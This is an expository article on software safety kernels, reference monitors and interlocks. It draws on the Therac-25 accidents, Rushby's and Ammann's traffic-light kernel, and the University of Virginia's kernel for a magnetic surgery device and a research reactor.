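# Safety kernels, command/monitor flight computers and the Simplex architecture

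## Why engineers put a trusted checker beside a complex program

In safety engineering, a trusted checker is a component that examines another component's output and can block or replace it before it does harm. Engineers add one when the main program is too complex for anyone to show that it will always behave safely. In the late 1980s, computer scientists proposed the safety kernel, a small software component that checks every safety-relevant operation and blocks any that would break a stated safety rule. In fly-by-wire airliners, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, manufacturers split the flight computer into a command channel, which drives the actuator, and a monitor channel, which computes the same command separately and compares the two. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s let a capable but unverified controller run a machine, with a simple, verified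 controller ready to take over. Researchers now put safety filters around controllers that learn from data. These filters pass safe actions and change or replace unsafe ones.

The simplest checker is an interlock with no software. An interlock prevents one event until another has happened, or for as long as some condition holds. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994) gives the example of a switch that breaks the circuit when someone opens the access door to high-voltage equipment. An engineer can test both of the switch's states, and it works the same way whatever the rest of the machine is doing.

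Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* how the Canadian manufacturer of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, replaced many traditional hardware interlocks with software checks. The machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators connected with the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but it had kept its hardware interlocks and injured nobody. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the Therac-20 could also run without its computer.

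It is easier to be sure of a small device than of a large program, even one in which nobody can find a fault. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 tried to repair its program. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that a correction plan for the Tyler error was already under way when a different software fault caused another accident, at Yakima, and that the US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. A later inspection, quoted in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, covered the code that scans the beam and selects its energy. The inspectors found no improper execution path, but they could not place high confidence in code that complex in the time they had, so the manufacturer retrofitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

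### The reference monitor and the security kernel

Computer security researchers had made a similar argument in the early 1970s, about hostile users rather than accidental faults. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why the operating systems of the day could not keep such users apart. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded in every known case. A failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

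The study recommended gathering the access checks in one place. Its central concept is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be thought of as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. A security kernel is a small software component that implements the reference monitor and enforces the access rules whatever other programs do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements.

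- Every access must go through it. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and somebody has to verify them too.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can also disable it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness engineers can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

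Anderson compared a real system with this list, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a simple reference monitor. But to use a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system did not qualify as the checker either. With its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

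Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, illustrates the same arrangement with clerks and a guard. Untrusted clerks work in separate offices according to their clearance, and folders lie in separate vaults according to their classification. A guard patrols the hallway between them. He lets a clerk fetch papers only from vaults at or below the clerk's own level, and deposit papers only in vaults at or above it. The guard is the reference monitor. A connecting door between two offices would make him useless however well he did his job, because a clerk with no clearance could walk through and copy what he saw. So of the three requirements, only correctness, which is easier to achieve in a small checker, is a property of the checker itself. Whether anyone can bypass it or tamper with it depends on its surroundings. Rushby adds that the guard would be unnecessary if the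 corridors were laid out cleverly enough to lead each clerk only to the vaults open to him.

The scheme was easier to describe than to use. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) discusses a program that queues files for a shared printer. The program has to run at the highest classification to read everybody's files. The military rule then forbids it to write to anything of lower classification, so it can't delete a less classified file after printing it. Designers solved this by exempting the program from the rule. Real systems came to contain many of these exempt "trusted processes", and each one added code outside the kernel that somebody had to verify. One system passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Its kernel allowed only upward traffic, so every downward message had to go through trusted processes. Verifying them took far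 more effort than the system's planners had expected.

The same paper describes a small design that looks much more like the safety mechanisms of later decades, though the resemblance does not show that they descend from it. A device encrypts the traffic between a computer and a network. The component on the computer's side is too large and complex to verify, and it needs an unencrypted path to the network side for packet headers. Rushby puts a "censor" on that path to check that whatever passes has the form of a legitimate header exchange rather than private data. He claims that a fairly simple censor can reduce leakage to an acceptable level, not that it can stop every leak. The large component can remain unverified because the censor and the encryption unit sit on the only two routes out of it.

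### Faults of commission and faults of omission

A fault of commission occurs when a system does something it must not do. For example, a radiation machine might fire its full beam while the beam-spreading equipment is out of position. A fault of omission occurs when a system fails to do something it must do, such as when a protection system doesn't shut down a nuclear reactor whose measurements have passed their limits.

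A safety kernel can help prevent harmful actions (errors of commission), but it does very little to prevent failures to take necessary ones (errors of omission). This is because, as Rushby explains in his 1994 survey, a kernel influences the programs above it only through the facilities it does not provide. If a kernel provides no way to open a certain valve, and no other way exists, no program above it can open the valve, however badly the program is written. But withholding facilities cannot make a program open the valve when the plant needs it open. Similarly, a kernel can prevent a weapon system from running its "fire" step before its "aim" step, but it cannot ensure that the aim is good. Rushby stated this limit formally in 1989.

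Careful design can sometimes make an omission safe. In an example Rushby retells, the reactor protection program compares plant variables with their limits and marks those that exceed them as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped variables shut the reactor down. The obvious way to write the program is to start with every variable untripped and mark the offenders one by one. If the program stalls halfway, the variables it has not reached stay untripped, and the reactor may run on when it should stop. The safer program starts with every variable tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. A stall then loses some electricity production, which makes the plant less reliable but not unsafe.

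This works because a reactor has a safe state to fall back on. So does a radiation machine, which can switch off its beam and postpone the treatment. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and Rushby gives flight control as the standard example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. Designers state the fault tolerance they want from such systems in sequences such as "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", which means that the system must stay fully operational after each of its first two failures and need only reach a safe condition after the third, for example by locking a control surface in its neutral position.

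The checker only has to cut the power if the machine is allowed to stop, but if the machine must keep working, another component has to take over immediately whenever the checker rejects an output. Engineers need grounds for trusting that component as well. Mistaken rejections also do more harm in the air than in a clinic, so a designer cannot simply make the checker stricter and assume the system is safer.

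### Four questions about any checker

Designs that set one component over another can look alike on a block diagram and still protect against quite different things. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What property does the checker test?
2. What information reaches it?
3. Must every command pass through it?
4. What happens when it refuses?

The property a checker enforces is nearly always narrower than safety. A security kernel tests whether a user has permission, and an interlock may test only whether a door is shut. Rushby divides error detection into checking for reasonableness and internal consistency, and comparing redundant computations. Comparison shows only that the computations agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Safety engineers also worry that a program may meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident because the specification was wrong. A checker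 that enforces the same specification will not prevent the accident.

The accident at Tyler in March 1986 shows that a checker depends on accurate input. As Leveson describes it, the Therac-25 measured its dose with ion chambers, which saturated under the concentrated beam and gave a low reading. The display showed 6 units delivered where the operator had asked for 202, and even a carefully verified decision rule would have reported an underdose from that reading. Later simulations put the actual dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180.

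Engineers can most easily confirm that every command must pass the checker when hardware enforces the rule. If a motor's only power line runs through a relay that the checker controls, they can inspect the wiring. In software, they have to rely on memory protection and on an accurate account of every path by which a program can reach the outside world. Designers also readily grant exceptions once a strict rule gets in the way of ordinary work, as they did for the trusted processes of the security kernels.

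A check gives much less protection than its logic would suggest if people learn to dismiss it. At Tyler, the Therac-25 stopped after the first overdose, displayed a cryptic error number and went into a "treatment pause", the milder of its two ways of shutting down. An operator could clear a pause with a single key, up to five times, before the machine required a complete reset. This operator had seen many stops, none of which had hurt anyone, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. She pressed the key, and the patient, who was getting up from the table, received a second burst. Leveson and Turner list among the eventual hardware corrections a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse.

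The case for a checker also depends on how it compares with the program it checks. Anderson's panel could assume the worst about every user's program because the kernel was to be small enough for complete analysis. A monitor channel in an airliner does roughly the same computation as the command channel beside it, so smallness can't be the reason to trust it. The command channel is also carefully developed, and the monitor guards against whatever faults remain. Its contribution is hard to measure, partly because no practical amount of testing can confirm the very low failure rates that aviation demands. Simplex and the safety filters start from an untrusted controller, so the safety argument has to rest on the checker and on whatever takes over when the checker rejects the controller's output, whether or not those parts are small.

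## Rushby's safety kernel and the traffic-light demonstration

A security kernel enforces its access rules whatever the other programs do, so engineers can leave most of the system unverified. At a symposium in Glasgow in October 1986, John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, asked whether a kernel could guarantee other properties in the same way, safety in particular. His book chapter *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. It stated that guarantee formally and, drawing on experience with secure systems, outlined a way to design systems around such a safety kernel.

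### Earlier proposals

Nancy Leveson, Timothy Shimeall, Janice Stolzy and Jeffrey Thomas proposed a trusted component for safety before Rushby did. Their paper *Design for Safe Software*, presented at an aerospace meeting in Reno, Nevada, in January 1983, proposed a general design for a safety monitor. *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) places it among the methods that detect an unsafe state while the program is running. Leveson writes that such a monitor should detect unsafe states quickly, so that the system spends little time in them; be independent of the application software, so that a fault in one cannot disable the other; and add as little complexity as possible. She thinks deciding what a monitor should check is harder than building one, and suggests taking the checks from the safety analysis that identified the hazards.

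A monitor that reacts to unsafe states also needs a way to undo them or limit the damage. Leveson points out that returning a program to an earlier state is enough only if the error has not yet affected anything outside the computer. Once a stepping motor has turned, restoring the computer's memory does not turn it back. A kernel that refuses the command before the motor moves avoids this problem.

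Peter Neumann's proposal appeared in September 1986, a month before the Glasgow symposium. As Leveson summarizes it, he wanted one hierarchical design to meet many requirements together, including reliability, security, privacy, timely response and safety. Its levels would reflect how critical each requirement was. Neumann was proposing how to organize an entire system, whereas Rushby was asking what a single small component could guarantee about the rest.

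Leveson also reports a suggestion much closer to Rushby's. In 1984, Landwehr proposed borrowing the practice of limiting authority from computer security. Designers would separate the safety-critical routines from the rest of the software and give the rest as little power as possible to trigger them. For example, the software might need several confirmations before it could arm a weapon. Leveson notes that the safety goal of having faults stop a weapon from working conflicts with the reliability goal of having it still work after a fault.

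Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, lists the work of Leveson's group and of Neumann among the proposals to use kernels for safety, but warns that the proposals differ. Knight and Wika, who were developing their own safety kernel at the University of Virginia, explain the main difference in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*. Rushby's kernel enforces certain safety rules whatever the application program does. Other designs called safety kernels, which Knight and Wika do not name, tended to offer services that enforced the rules only if the application used them properly. For example, a routine that checks the dose before an X-ray tube fires is useful only if the programmer remembers to call it, whereas a kernel of Rushby's kind gives the program no other way to fire the tube.

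### Rushby's two conditions

Paul Ammann, a software engineering researcher at George Mason University, adopted Rushby's model and restated it as two conditions, where P is the safety rule.

1. The kernel must control every variable that P mentions. If P depends on something that another component can change, the kernel cannot guarantee P by itself.
2. Nothing that happens outside the kernel may make P false.

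Rushby's formal version of the second condition is

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

op stands for any operation the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and op\* for all sequences of such operations. P(α) means that P holds for the sequence α. In words, the rule must hold whatever operations the system performs, in any order.

The formula does not mention what the application program is meant to do. P has to hold for every sequence a program could produce, whether the program is written well or badly. It has to hold even if the programmer is trying to violate it, as designers of security kernels assume.

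There are infinitely many sequences of operations, so engineers cannot check them one by one. They can instead show that P is true at the start and that no single operation can make it false, which means P stays true after any number of operations. An operation outside the kernel cannot make P false if it cannot alter any of the variables in P. When this holds for every outside operation, engineers need to check only the kernel's own operations, and a good kernel has few of them.

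This reasoning works well for a rule such as "the north–south and east–west lights are never green together", because the kernel can refuse any request that would break it. It does not work for a rule such as "a car waiting at a red light gets a green light within two minutes". If a car arrives and the program requests nothing for two minutes, the rule is broken, but the kernel had no request to refuse. The formula covers every sequence, including those in which the program stops too early, so P cannot depend on the program doing anything further. A kernel can therefore prevent faults of commission but not faults of omission.

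Many real safety requirements are of the second kind, including Ammann's first example, the prompt shutdown of an overheating reactor. A component that only accepts or refuses requests cannot enforce this requirement, so the trusted component would have to monitor the sensor and issue the shutdown command itself.

Leveson describes a system that took this route, J. C. Higgs's software for governing a turbine-generator. It had to close the steam valves within a few hundred milliseconds when needed and never open them spuriously. Higgs put the functions that could prevent a disaster in a small base level, written in assembly language and stored permanently in the machine. The less important governing and supervisory functions ran on a separate processor, and losing them would neither endanger the turbine nor shut it down. If the base level failed one of its self-checks, fail-safe hardware returned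 its output to a safe state. Unlike a pure kernel, the base level protects against a failure to close the valves, but it has to do part of the control work itself, and its self-checking code has to be practically free of errors.

In his 1994 survey, Rushby says the behavior a kernel can control is mainly communication. For example, a kernel can isolate programs from each other or permit only certain channels between them. He also considers whether a kernel could produce desirable behavior by offering the only way to do something, but regards this as a secondary effect.

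### Ammann's kernel for a traffic light

Rushby outlined some applications only briefly in his chapter. Ammann worked one of them out at length in a report of July 1994, revised in January 1995. He started from the safety provisions of an American standard for traffic-light controllers, wrote a specification in the mathematical notation Z, and sketched an implementation in Ada.

A traffic-light controller is more complex than it may seem. Ammann reports that its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. The controller takes input from sensors in the road, from a network and from its own front panel, and it has to give way to emergency vehicles. It may have to reject a change of light that comes over the network but accept the same change from a person at the panel. Ammann also cites a 1994 study by Gowen and Collofello that used a version of the traffic-light problem to compare verification methods.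 Most of the programs in the study contained hidden safety-critical faults.

The kernel records the color of the light for each direction of traffic and when it last changed. A "direction" can be as specific as a left turn onto a particular road. The kernel also stores a list of conflicting pairs of directions and tracks which of three modes the intersection is in. In normal operation, the lights go from green to yellow to red. In automatic flash, they blink red or yellow, and some may be dark. Start-up flash is both the initial state and the state the intersection enters after an error.

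For each direction, a traffic engineer sets two delays. The yellow change time, between 3 and 25.5 seconds, is how long the light must stay yellow before it turns red. The red clearance time, between 0 and 25.5 seconds, is how long it must then stay red before a conflicting light turns green. Ammann's safety rule P consists of four predicates, all of which must hold:

- P1: In normal operation and automatic flash, at least one light in every conflicting pair is red.
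- P2: Outside start-up flash, a light may change from red to another color only if the red clearance time has passed for every conflicting direction.
- P3: In normal operation, a light may change from yellow to another color only after its yellow change time has passed.
- P4: After an error, the intersection must stay in start-up flash for a minimum period, which the standard sets at between 6 and 16 seconds.

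The rest of the software can change a light only by calling one of the kernel's seven operations. All but one of these have preconditions, and the kernel refuses a call that does not meet them. ToGreen turns a light green. The intersection must be in normal operation, the light must be red, and the light for every conflicting direction must have been red for at least its clearance time. ToRed turns a light red. It also requires normal operation, and the light must be yellow and must satisfy

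clock − lastchanged(d) ≥ YellowChange(d)

where d is the direction and lastchanged(d) is the recorded time of its last change.

ToYellow has no time limit, although the standard gives every green light a minimum duration of between 1 and 255 seconds. Ammann first shows a draft that enforces this minimum, then removes the check. He argues that ending a green light early is not a safety failure and may be necessary to let an emergency vehicle through. A kernel that enforced the minimum would block that change. The rest of the software can still enforce the minimum in ordinary traffic. By leaving the rule out of the kernel, Ammann avoided the kind of exemption that security kernels had to grant to trusted processes.

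To prove that the kernel maintains P, he looks for the operations that could break each predicate. P1 is an invariant of the specification, so it must be true before and after every kernel operation. Software outside the kernel cannot make it false, assuming that software cannot write to the variables. For P2, he finds by inspection that two operations, ToGreen and BeginAutomaticFlash, can change a red light outside start-up flash. ToGreen's preconditions include the required clearance times. BeginAutomaticFlash is stricter and requires every light at the intersection to have been red for its clearance time. Only ToRed can end a yellow light in normal operation, and only ClearError can clear an error. The preconditions of both include the necessary waiting time, so P3 and P4 hold.

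The formal analysis also showed that the specification lacked an assumption. It said that if one direction conflicts with a second, the second conflicts with the first, but it did not forbid a direction from conflicting with itself. The light for such a direction would have to stay red forever, so Ammann notes that the specification needs a constraint to exclude this case.

Ammann's proofs of the timing rules also depend on the kernel recording the time whenever a light changes. He says that somebody has to establish this, perhaps by inspection. However, his BeginAutomaticFlash changes the lights without updating the recorded times. This is harmless because the intersection can return to normal operation only through BeginNormalOperation, which turns every light red and records the current time for each. A reader can confirm this in a few minutes by following the seven operations, but settling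 such a question in 10 megabytes of source code would take far longer.

### A faulty program and the calls the kernel refuses

Ammann took an example from Leveson, Cha and Shimeall (1991) to see how the kernel would treat a program with a real mistake in it. They had used a small Ada program for a traffic light to demonstrate software fault tree analysis, in which the analyst assumes that the program has done something hazardous and works backward through the code to find how that could have happened. One part of the program served cars from the east and west, and another served those from the north and south.

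The analysis uncovered a dangerous sequence of events, which Ammann rewrites as calls to his kernel. The east–west light starts green and the north–south light starts red. The program turns the east–west light yellow, waits one second, then turns it red and the north–south light green. Finally, it turns the north–south light red and the east–west light green. The north–south light never shows yellow, so drivers coming from the north have no warning before it turns red and the cross traffic gets a green light.

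Ammann places the problem in the last step, where the kernel rejects the call to turn the north–south light red because the light is green and ToRed accepts only a yellow light. But his own specification requires a yellow light to last at least 3 seconds, and the program waits for only one, so the kernel should already reject the first call to ToRed.

The table traces the calls under two timing assumptions. The middle column assumes that one second of yellow is enough and that no red clearance time applies. The right-hand column uses the 3-second minimum. Both columns assume that the program continues after a refusal.

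| Call | If one second of yellow were enough | With the 3-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ToYellow(EastWest) | Accepted | Accepted |
| ToRed(EastWest) | Accepted | Refused: yellow for only one second |
| ToGreen(NorthSouth) | Accepted | Refused: east–west is still yellow |
| ToRed(NorthSouth) | Refused: north–south is green, not yellow | Refused: north–south is already red |
| ToGreen(EastWest) | Refused: north–south is still green | Refused: east–west is yellow, not red |

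In both cases the kernel prevents the dangerous change. With the 3-second minimum, however, it turns a fault of commission into a fault of omission, because the sequence ends with the east–west light still yellow and the north–south traffic still waiting. The intersection stays like that until the program makes another request that the kernel can accept.

Ammann does not specify how the program handles a refusal. The kernel might raise an exception, write an entry in a log or return an error code. If the program ignored the refusal, it might continue as though the light had changed and base its next requests on that error.

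Ammann presents the kernel as a complement to fault tree analysis, which can find mistakes before installation but may miss some. While the program is running, the kernel detects every attempt to violate P, including those caused by undiscovered mistakes, but the mistakes remain in the program until a programmer corrects them.

### The hardware unit outside the controller

Traffic lights already had a safety device when Ammann wrote. The standard describes a Malfunction Management Unit, hardware outside the controller that checks the signals for conflicts and for delays that are too short. If it detects an unsafe condition, it forces the intersection into a safe state such as start-up flash. Leveson mentions the blinking red light as an example of an intermediate safe state, which maintains reduced service where a complete shutdown would be dangerous.

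Ammann gives two reasons for adding a kernel inside the controller. The first is that the kernel works from more exact information. Suppose an engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red clearance for one direction, so that a conflicting light may turn green no sooner than 6 seconds after the yellow begins. If a faulty program tries to turn that light green after 5 seconds, the hardware unit allows it, because the unit applies the same 2.6-second limit to every direction at every intersection. The kernel uses the engineer's figures, so it rejects the call to ToRed if the program cut the yellow short, or the call to ToGreen if it cut the clearance short.

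The unit's limit is low because some intersections need longer delays than others, and drivers would not put up with the longest delay everywhere. A fixed limit that suits all intersections has to be weak at those that need the most time.

The second reason is that the kernel acts earlier, stopping an unsafe command before it leaves the controller. The software then has a chance to recover, and drivers may never notice. The kernel can also log the refused command as evidence of a software defect. When the hardware unit intervenes, drivers always see the failure, and the cause is less clear because a bad command from the software and a short circuit could have produced the same signals.

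The hardware unit, however, can detect faults that the kernel cannot. A short circuit may light two conflicting green lamps even though the controller has issued a safe series of commands. The unit detects the conflict because it checks the signals themselves. It also handles voltage spikes, low voltage and power interruptions. Ammann considers it a safety kernel for the traffic light as a whole and does not propose to replace it.

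### Where the guarantee stops

A light that stays red forever satisfies all four predicates. P1 can require a light to be red but never green. P2 applies only when a light stops being red, P3 only when it stops being yellow, and P4 only when the intersection recovers from an error. A program could therefore crash with every light red without violating any predicate the kernel enforces. Ammann says that an interruption of service at a traffic light is a safety concern, but his predicates don't cover it, so the rest of the software has to handle it.

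A faulty program could also keep the intersection flashing. RegisterError, the operation that reports an error and switches to start-up flash, has no preconditions, and each call restarts the minimum flashing period. That period is at least 6 seconds, so a program that called RegisterError every 5 seconds would never let the intersection return to normal.

The predicates do not constrain what the lights show during start-up flash. Ammann treats conflicting lights as irrelevant in that mode and suggests solid red with flashing yellow as one possible pattern. A kernel that left two conflicting lights green during start-up flash would still satisfy P1 to P4, so some other part of the system has to make sure that the flashing pattern is safe.

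The short circuit shows why Rushby's first condition matters. The kernel controls a variable that records the color of each light, but not the wiring or the lamps. P is a statement about that variable, so it remains true when a short circuit lights the wrong lamp and two streams of traffic meet in the intersection. Software outside the kernel can report such a fault to the kernel by calling RegisterError, but something has to detect the fault first.

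The clock raises a similar problem. P2, P3 and P4 compare a recorded time with the current time, which Ammann's sketch takes from Ada's standard calendar package. If anything moved that clock forward by ten seconds, the kernel could accept a yellow light that had lasted only one second. To meet the first condition strictly, a designer would have to put the clock under the kernel's control as well, or show separately that nothing else can change it.

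The kernel also depends on people configuring it correctly. If an engineer forgets to list two directions as conflicting, the kernel will let both lights turn green. Ammann calls the choice of safety predicates crucial but leaves it outside the scope of his work.

Ammann describes his work as a demonstration that a kernel is feasible. The demonstration is on paper, and he does not report putting the kernel into a working traffic controller. He calls his proofs informal sketches, and he rates the stages of the work at 1 or 2 on Rushby's scale of formality, which runs from 0 (informal) to 3 (theorems proved by machine). The Ada code is a set of excerpts and contains an error that a compiler would reject, because the lists of possible values for the mode and the status are swapped. Students in Ammann's course on formal methods used the kernel as a term project in the fall of 1994.

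The demonstration supports Rushby's main claim by showing that an engineer can write down the safety rules for a realistic device, enforce them with seven operations, and check those operations without reading the rest of the program. It is weaker evidence for Ammann's further conclusion that a kernel is desirable, because Ammann's report gives no figures for how many dangerous faults in real controllers are forbidden commands, or for how often refusing a command would leave an intersection stuck.

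## Safety kernels for a surgical device, a research reactor and railway signals

Ammann worked out his traffic-light kernel on paper. Meanwhile, Kevin Wika and John Knight at the University of Virginia were developing a safety kernel for an experimental brain-surgery device and had begun a similar study of the university's nuclear research reactor. In Austria, a railway supplier already had a related design in service, the Elektra system, which controls the points and signals at stations. A component called the "safety bag" checks each command against separately written safety rules before the system carries it out.

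### The surgical device and the reactor

The Magnetic Stereotaxis System moves a small magnet, the "seed", through a patient's brain to a place that needs treatment, such as a tumor. Physicists at Virginia and neurosurgeons at the University of Iowa developed it together. Six superconducting electromagnets surround the patient's head, and the software can steer the seed along a curved path by changing their currents. The seed could then deliver a drug, or a radio-frequency source outside the head could heat the seed.

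Two X-ray cameras at right angles track the seed and markers on the skull. The software calculates the seed's position from the X-ray pictures and draws it on magnetic resonance images taken before the operation, so the surgeon never sees the X-ray pictures themselves. The surgeon enters a direction and a distance, and the software works out six currents.

Knight, Cass and colleagues, in *Testing a Safety-Critical Application*, describe several ways the surgical device could injure a patient. The software could steer the seed into critical brain tissue. A magnet or its power supply could fail and distort the field, and the software would then have to shut down the other magnets quickly. In some parts of the field, the seed can accelerate once it starts to move. A small error in calibrating the cameras also produces a large error in the position that the surgeon sees.

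The group had hoped to keep the software extremely simple. But the surgeon needed several high-resolution displays, which took so much computation that the programs had to run on separate networked computers. The programs also relied on Unix and the X Windows graphics system, off-the-shelf software that the group did not control, and nobody could expect to verify all of this.

The 2-megawatt research reactor was built in 1959, with its core in a pool of water. Three control rods could "scram" the reactor, or shut it down in an emergency, and a fourth regulated its power. Knight and Wika were just starting this second study in 1994. They were creating software for a new digital control system, not analyzing the reactor's existing controls.

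### Sorting 85 safety policies

Knight and Wika use the term "safety policy" for a rule that software must enforce to avoid a hazard. They identified 42 policies for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. The reactor count was preliminary, and they expected it to rise. Three of the surgical policies are:

- If the seed moves faster than 2.0 millimeters per second, the coil currents must go to zero.
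- An X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again.
- The total X-ray dose during an operation must stay below 100 millirem.

One reactor policy limits the withdrawal speed of the control rods to 1.5 millimeters per second. Others require a scram, for example when power exceeds 125% of the maximum or cooling water flow drops below 3,400 liters per minute.

Policies like these come from a safety analysis, in which engineers put each hazard at the top of a fault tree and work down through the failures that could cause it. Knight and Wika found that the trees for computer-controlled devices followed a common pattern, and they grouped their policies into twelve categories based on where the failure each policy addressed appeared in that pattern. Some categories covered the operation or failure of devices, while others covered matters further from the hardware, such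 as operator input, the information shown to the operator, and configuration data.

They assigned their prototype kernel the six categories nearest the top of the tree and most closely tied to the devices. The devices are what hurt people, so a check on a device protects the patient from many causes at once. For example, the kernel can refuse a premature "on" command to an X-ray source whether the mistake began with the surgeon, a display program or the control program.

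Policies in the other six categories, including those on operator input and configuration data, stayed outside the kernel. Knight and Wika judged that adding them would bring smaller benefits and would harm quality assurance, cost and performance, though they did not argue that a kernel could never enforce them. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) similarly considered how critical each policy was, and whether moving it into the kernel would make the kernel and the application simpler or harder to verify.

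Knight and Wika found the safety requirements of the two machines "remarkably similar in basic form" and concluded that one reusable kernel could probably serve many applications. Their evidence is thin, because they tested the categories on the same 85 policies that had suggested them, and about half of those policies came from a reactor study that had barely begun. They also don't say how many policies fall into each category. The 85 policies therefore give an idea of how many rules designers may have to write, but not how many a kernel can enforce.

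### A kernel that also acts

Like Rushby's kernel, the Virginia kernel enforces its policies whatever the application does, but it differs from his model in what it must do to enforce them. Rushby's guarantee covers faults of commission and requires the kernel to control every variable in the safety rule. The 0.2-second policy fits this well because every command to the X-ray source goes through the kernel, which can record when the source went off and refuse to turn it on too soon.

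Refusing commands is not enough to enforce the policy on the seed's speed, because the magnetic field may accelerate the seed without a new command. Like the scram policies, this policy needs a component that monitors the equipment and acts. Knight's *Safety Analysis* therefore describes a kernel that monitors the devices' actions and status and the application software's status, as well as the requests that programs make.

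A small kernel can take on this extra work because both machines have a simple safe response. Cutting the currents stops the magnetic seed, and a scram shuts down the reactor. Knight, in *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications*, notes that it is acceptable for many medical systems to do less than they should, or nothing at all, as long as they do no harm. The kernel therefore doesn't need the logic for steering the seed through the brain.

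Some policies would be harder for a kernel to enforce. One requires the software to adjust the reactor's regulating rod at least once per second, based on the reactor's power. A kernel with a clock could detect a missed adjustment, but to make the adjustment itself, it would need its own copy of the control calculation. Otherwise it would have to scram a reactor that might have nothing else wrong with it. Another policy requires the reactor's state to respond when the control settings change. A kernel can check this only if it contains a model of how the reactor should respond, and the more accurate the model, the more engineers have to verify.

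Knight and Wika gave the kernel complete responsibility for enforcing certain important policies and had it provide "enforcement support" for others. The guarantee is weaker for the second kind because the application must do part of the enforcement. They had criticized earlier safety kernels for depending on the application in this way.

### Unreliable software above and below

Every command from the application to the devices has to go through the kernel. In Knight and Wika's diagrams, the kernel sits on top of an operating system and the computer's hardware. It therefore depends on the operating system to run it on time and to keep anything from tampering with it or bypassing it, yet nobody could expect to verify the operating system.

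Wika and Knight say their work on the surgical device made them face this problem. They recognized that a kernel would generally have to coexist with a large amount of potentially unreliable software, and they designed theirs for surroundings that were unreliable or at least of unknown quality.

Knight and Wika list four ways for the kernel to find out that a device has failed:

- The device reports the failure.
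- An assertion about the device's surroundings turns out to be false.
- The device does not respond to a command.
- The kernel stops receiving a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the device is still working.

The last two matter because a dead device may be unable to report anything. But if the kernel itself stops running, its checks stop too, and some other mechanism would have to detect the failure and put the devices into a safe state.

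In *On the enforcement of software safety policies* (1995), Wika and Knight examine what a kernel needs to enforce policies dependably. In his doctoral work, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), Wika concludes that the kernel can enforce policies reliably "in spite of certain component failures". He does not claim that it would survive every failure of the computer or operating system beneath it.

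### Generating the kernel from a policy language

Wika also designed a special-purpose language for describing a kernel. A translator generates the kernel's source code from the description. The twelve categories are useful here because many policies have the same form and differ only in their details.

The rule about the X-ray source, for example, might have the general form "device D must have been off for at least t seconds before it comes on". An engineer who fills in the X-ray source for D and 0.2 for t gets the surgical policy. The same form could serve a different machine with another device and time. Wika and Knight hoped that this reuse would reduce the cost of safety-critical software, which companies usually write from scratch for each application.

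The translator saves programming and prevents some copying errors. It cannot check whether 0.2 seconds is the right figure or whether the safety analysis has missed a hazard. The translator itself must also be verified, since a mistake in it could affect every kernel it generates.

### Testing the surgical software

Knight reports that the group generated a kernel from a formal specification of the policies and built it into the surgical software, where tests showed "excellent performance". Wika adds that several methods of analyzing and testing the kernel proved feasible. These results show that the kernel ran as part of a realistic system, but not what fraction of unsafe commands it would catch.

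Knight and colleagues' plan for testing the complete software replaced the real magnets with a simulator and the X-ray cameras with artificial images. These images had realistic distortion and backgrounds from the real equipment. An added module, the "Pseudo User", entered commands as though a surgeon were pressing buttons on the screen, so the tests could run without anyone present.

The software's answers were also hard to check. To move the seed, the software calculates six coil currents from a desired force. Infinitely many combinations of currents produce the same force, and no known method finds the best one. The software therefore uses complex approximations, and a tester cannot simply look up the correct currents.

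The group's solution was a reversal check, which calculates the input of a computation from its output:

1. The software receives a desired force and calculates six currents.
2. The check takes those currents and calculates the force they would produce. This direction is simple and exact.
3. The check compares this force with the one that the surgeon's command required.

If the two forces agree, the currents are right unless errors in the two calculations cancel out, which Knight and colleagues consider unlikely over many tests. The same check can run during surgery. One of the 42 policies requires it to confirm, before the seed moves, that the requested currents will push the seed within 5 degrees of the desired direction.

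To make exhaustive tests possible, the group limited what the software could do. It rounded the angles that a surgeon entered to a tenth of a degree and the seed's position to points on a grid, spaced for example 0.5 millimeters apart. It also allowed only a fixed set of forces. This made the number of possible movements finite, and the group estimated that a computer could try them all in hundreds of hours. Testing whether the imaging software could locate an object anywhere in the operating region would take only hours.

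This is a clever way to get a firm result from testing, but the result is narrow. The imaging test would not show that the software could find the seed in a noisy picture or distinguish it from other objects. Less obviously, trying every movement once would not fully test how the software calculates the currents. The software is designed to keep the new currents close to the previous ones, so the same movement can lead to different currents depending on what came before. The reversal check during surgery would cover some of this gap, since it examines the currents the software has actually chosen.

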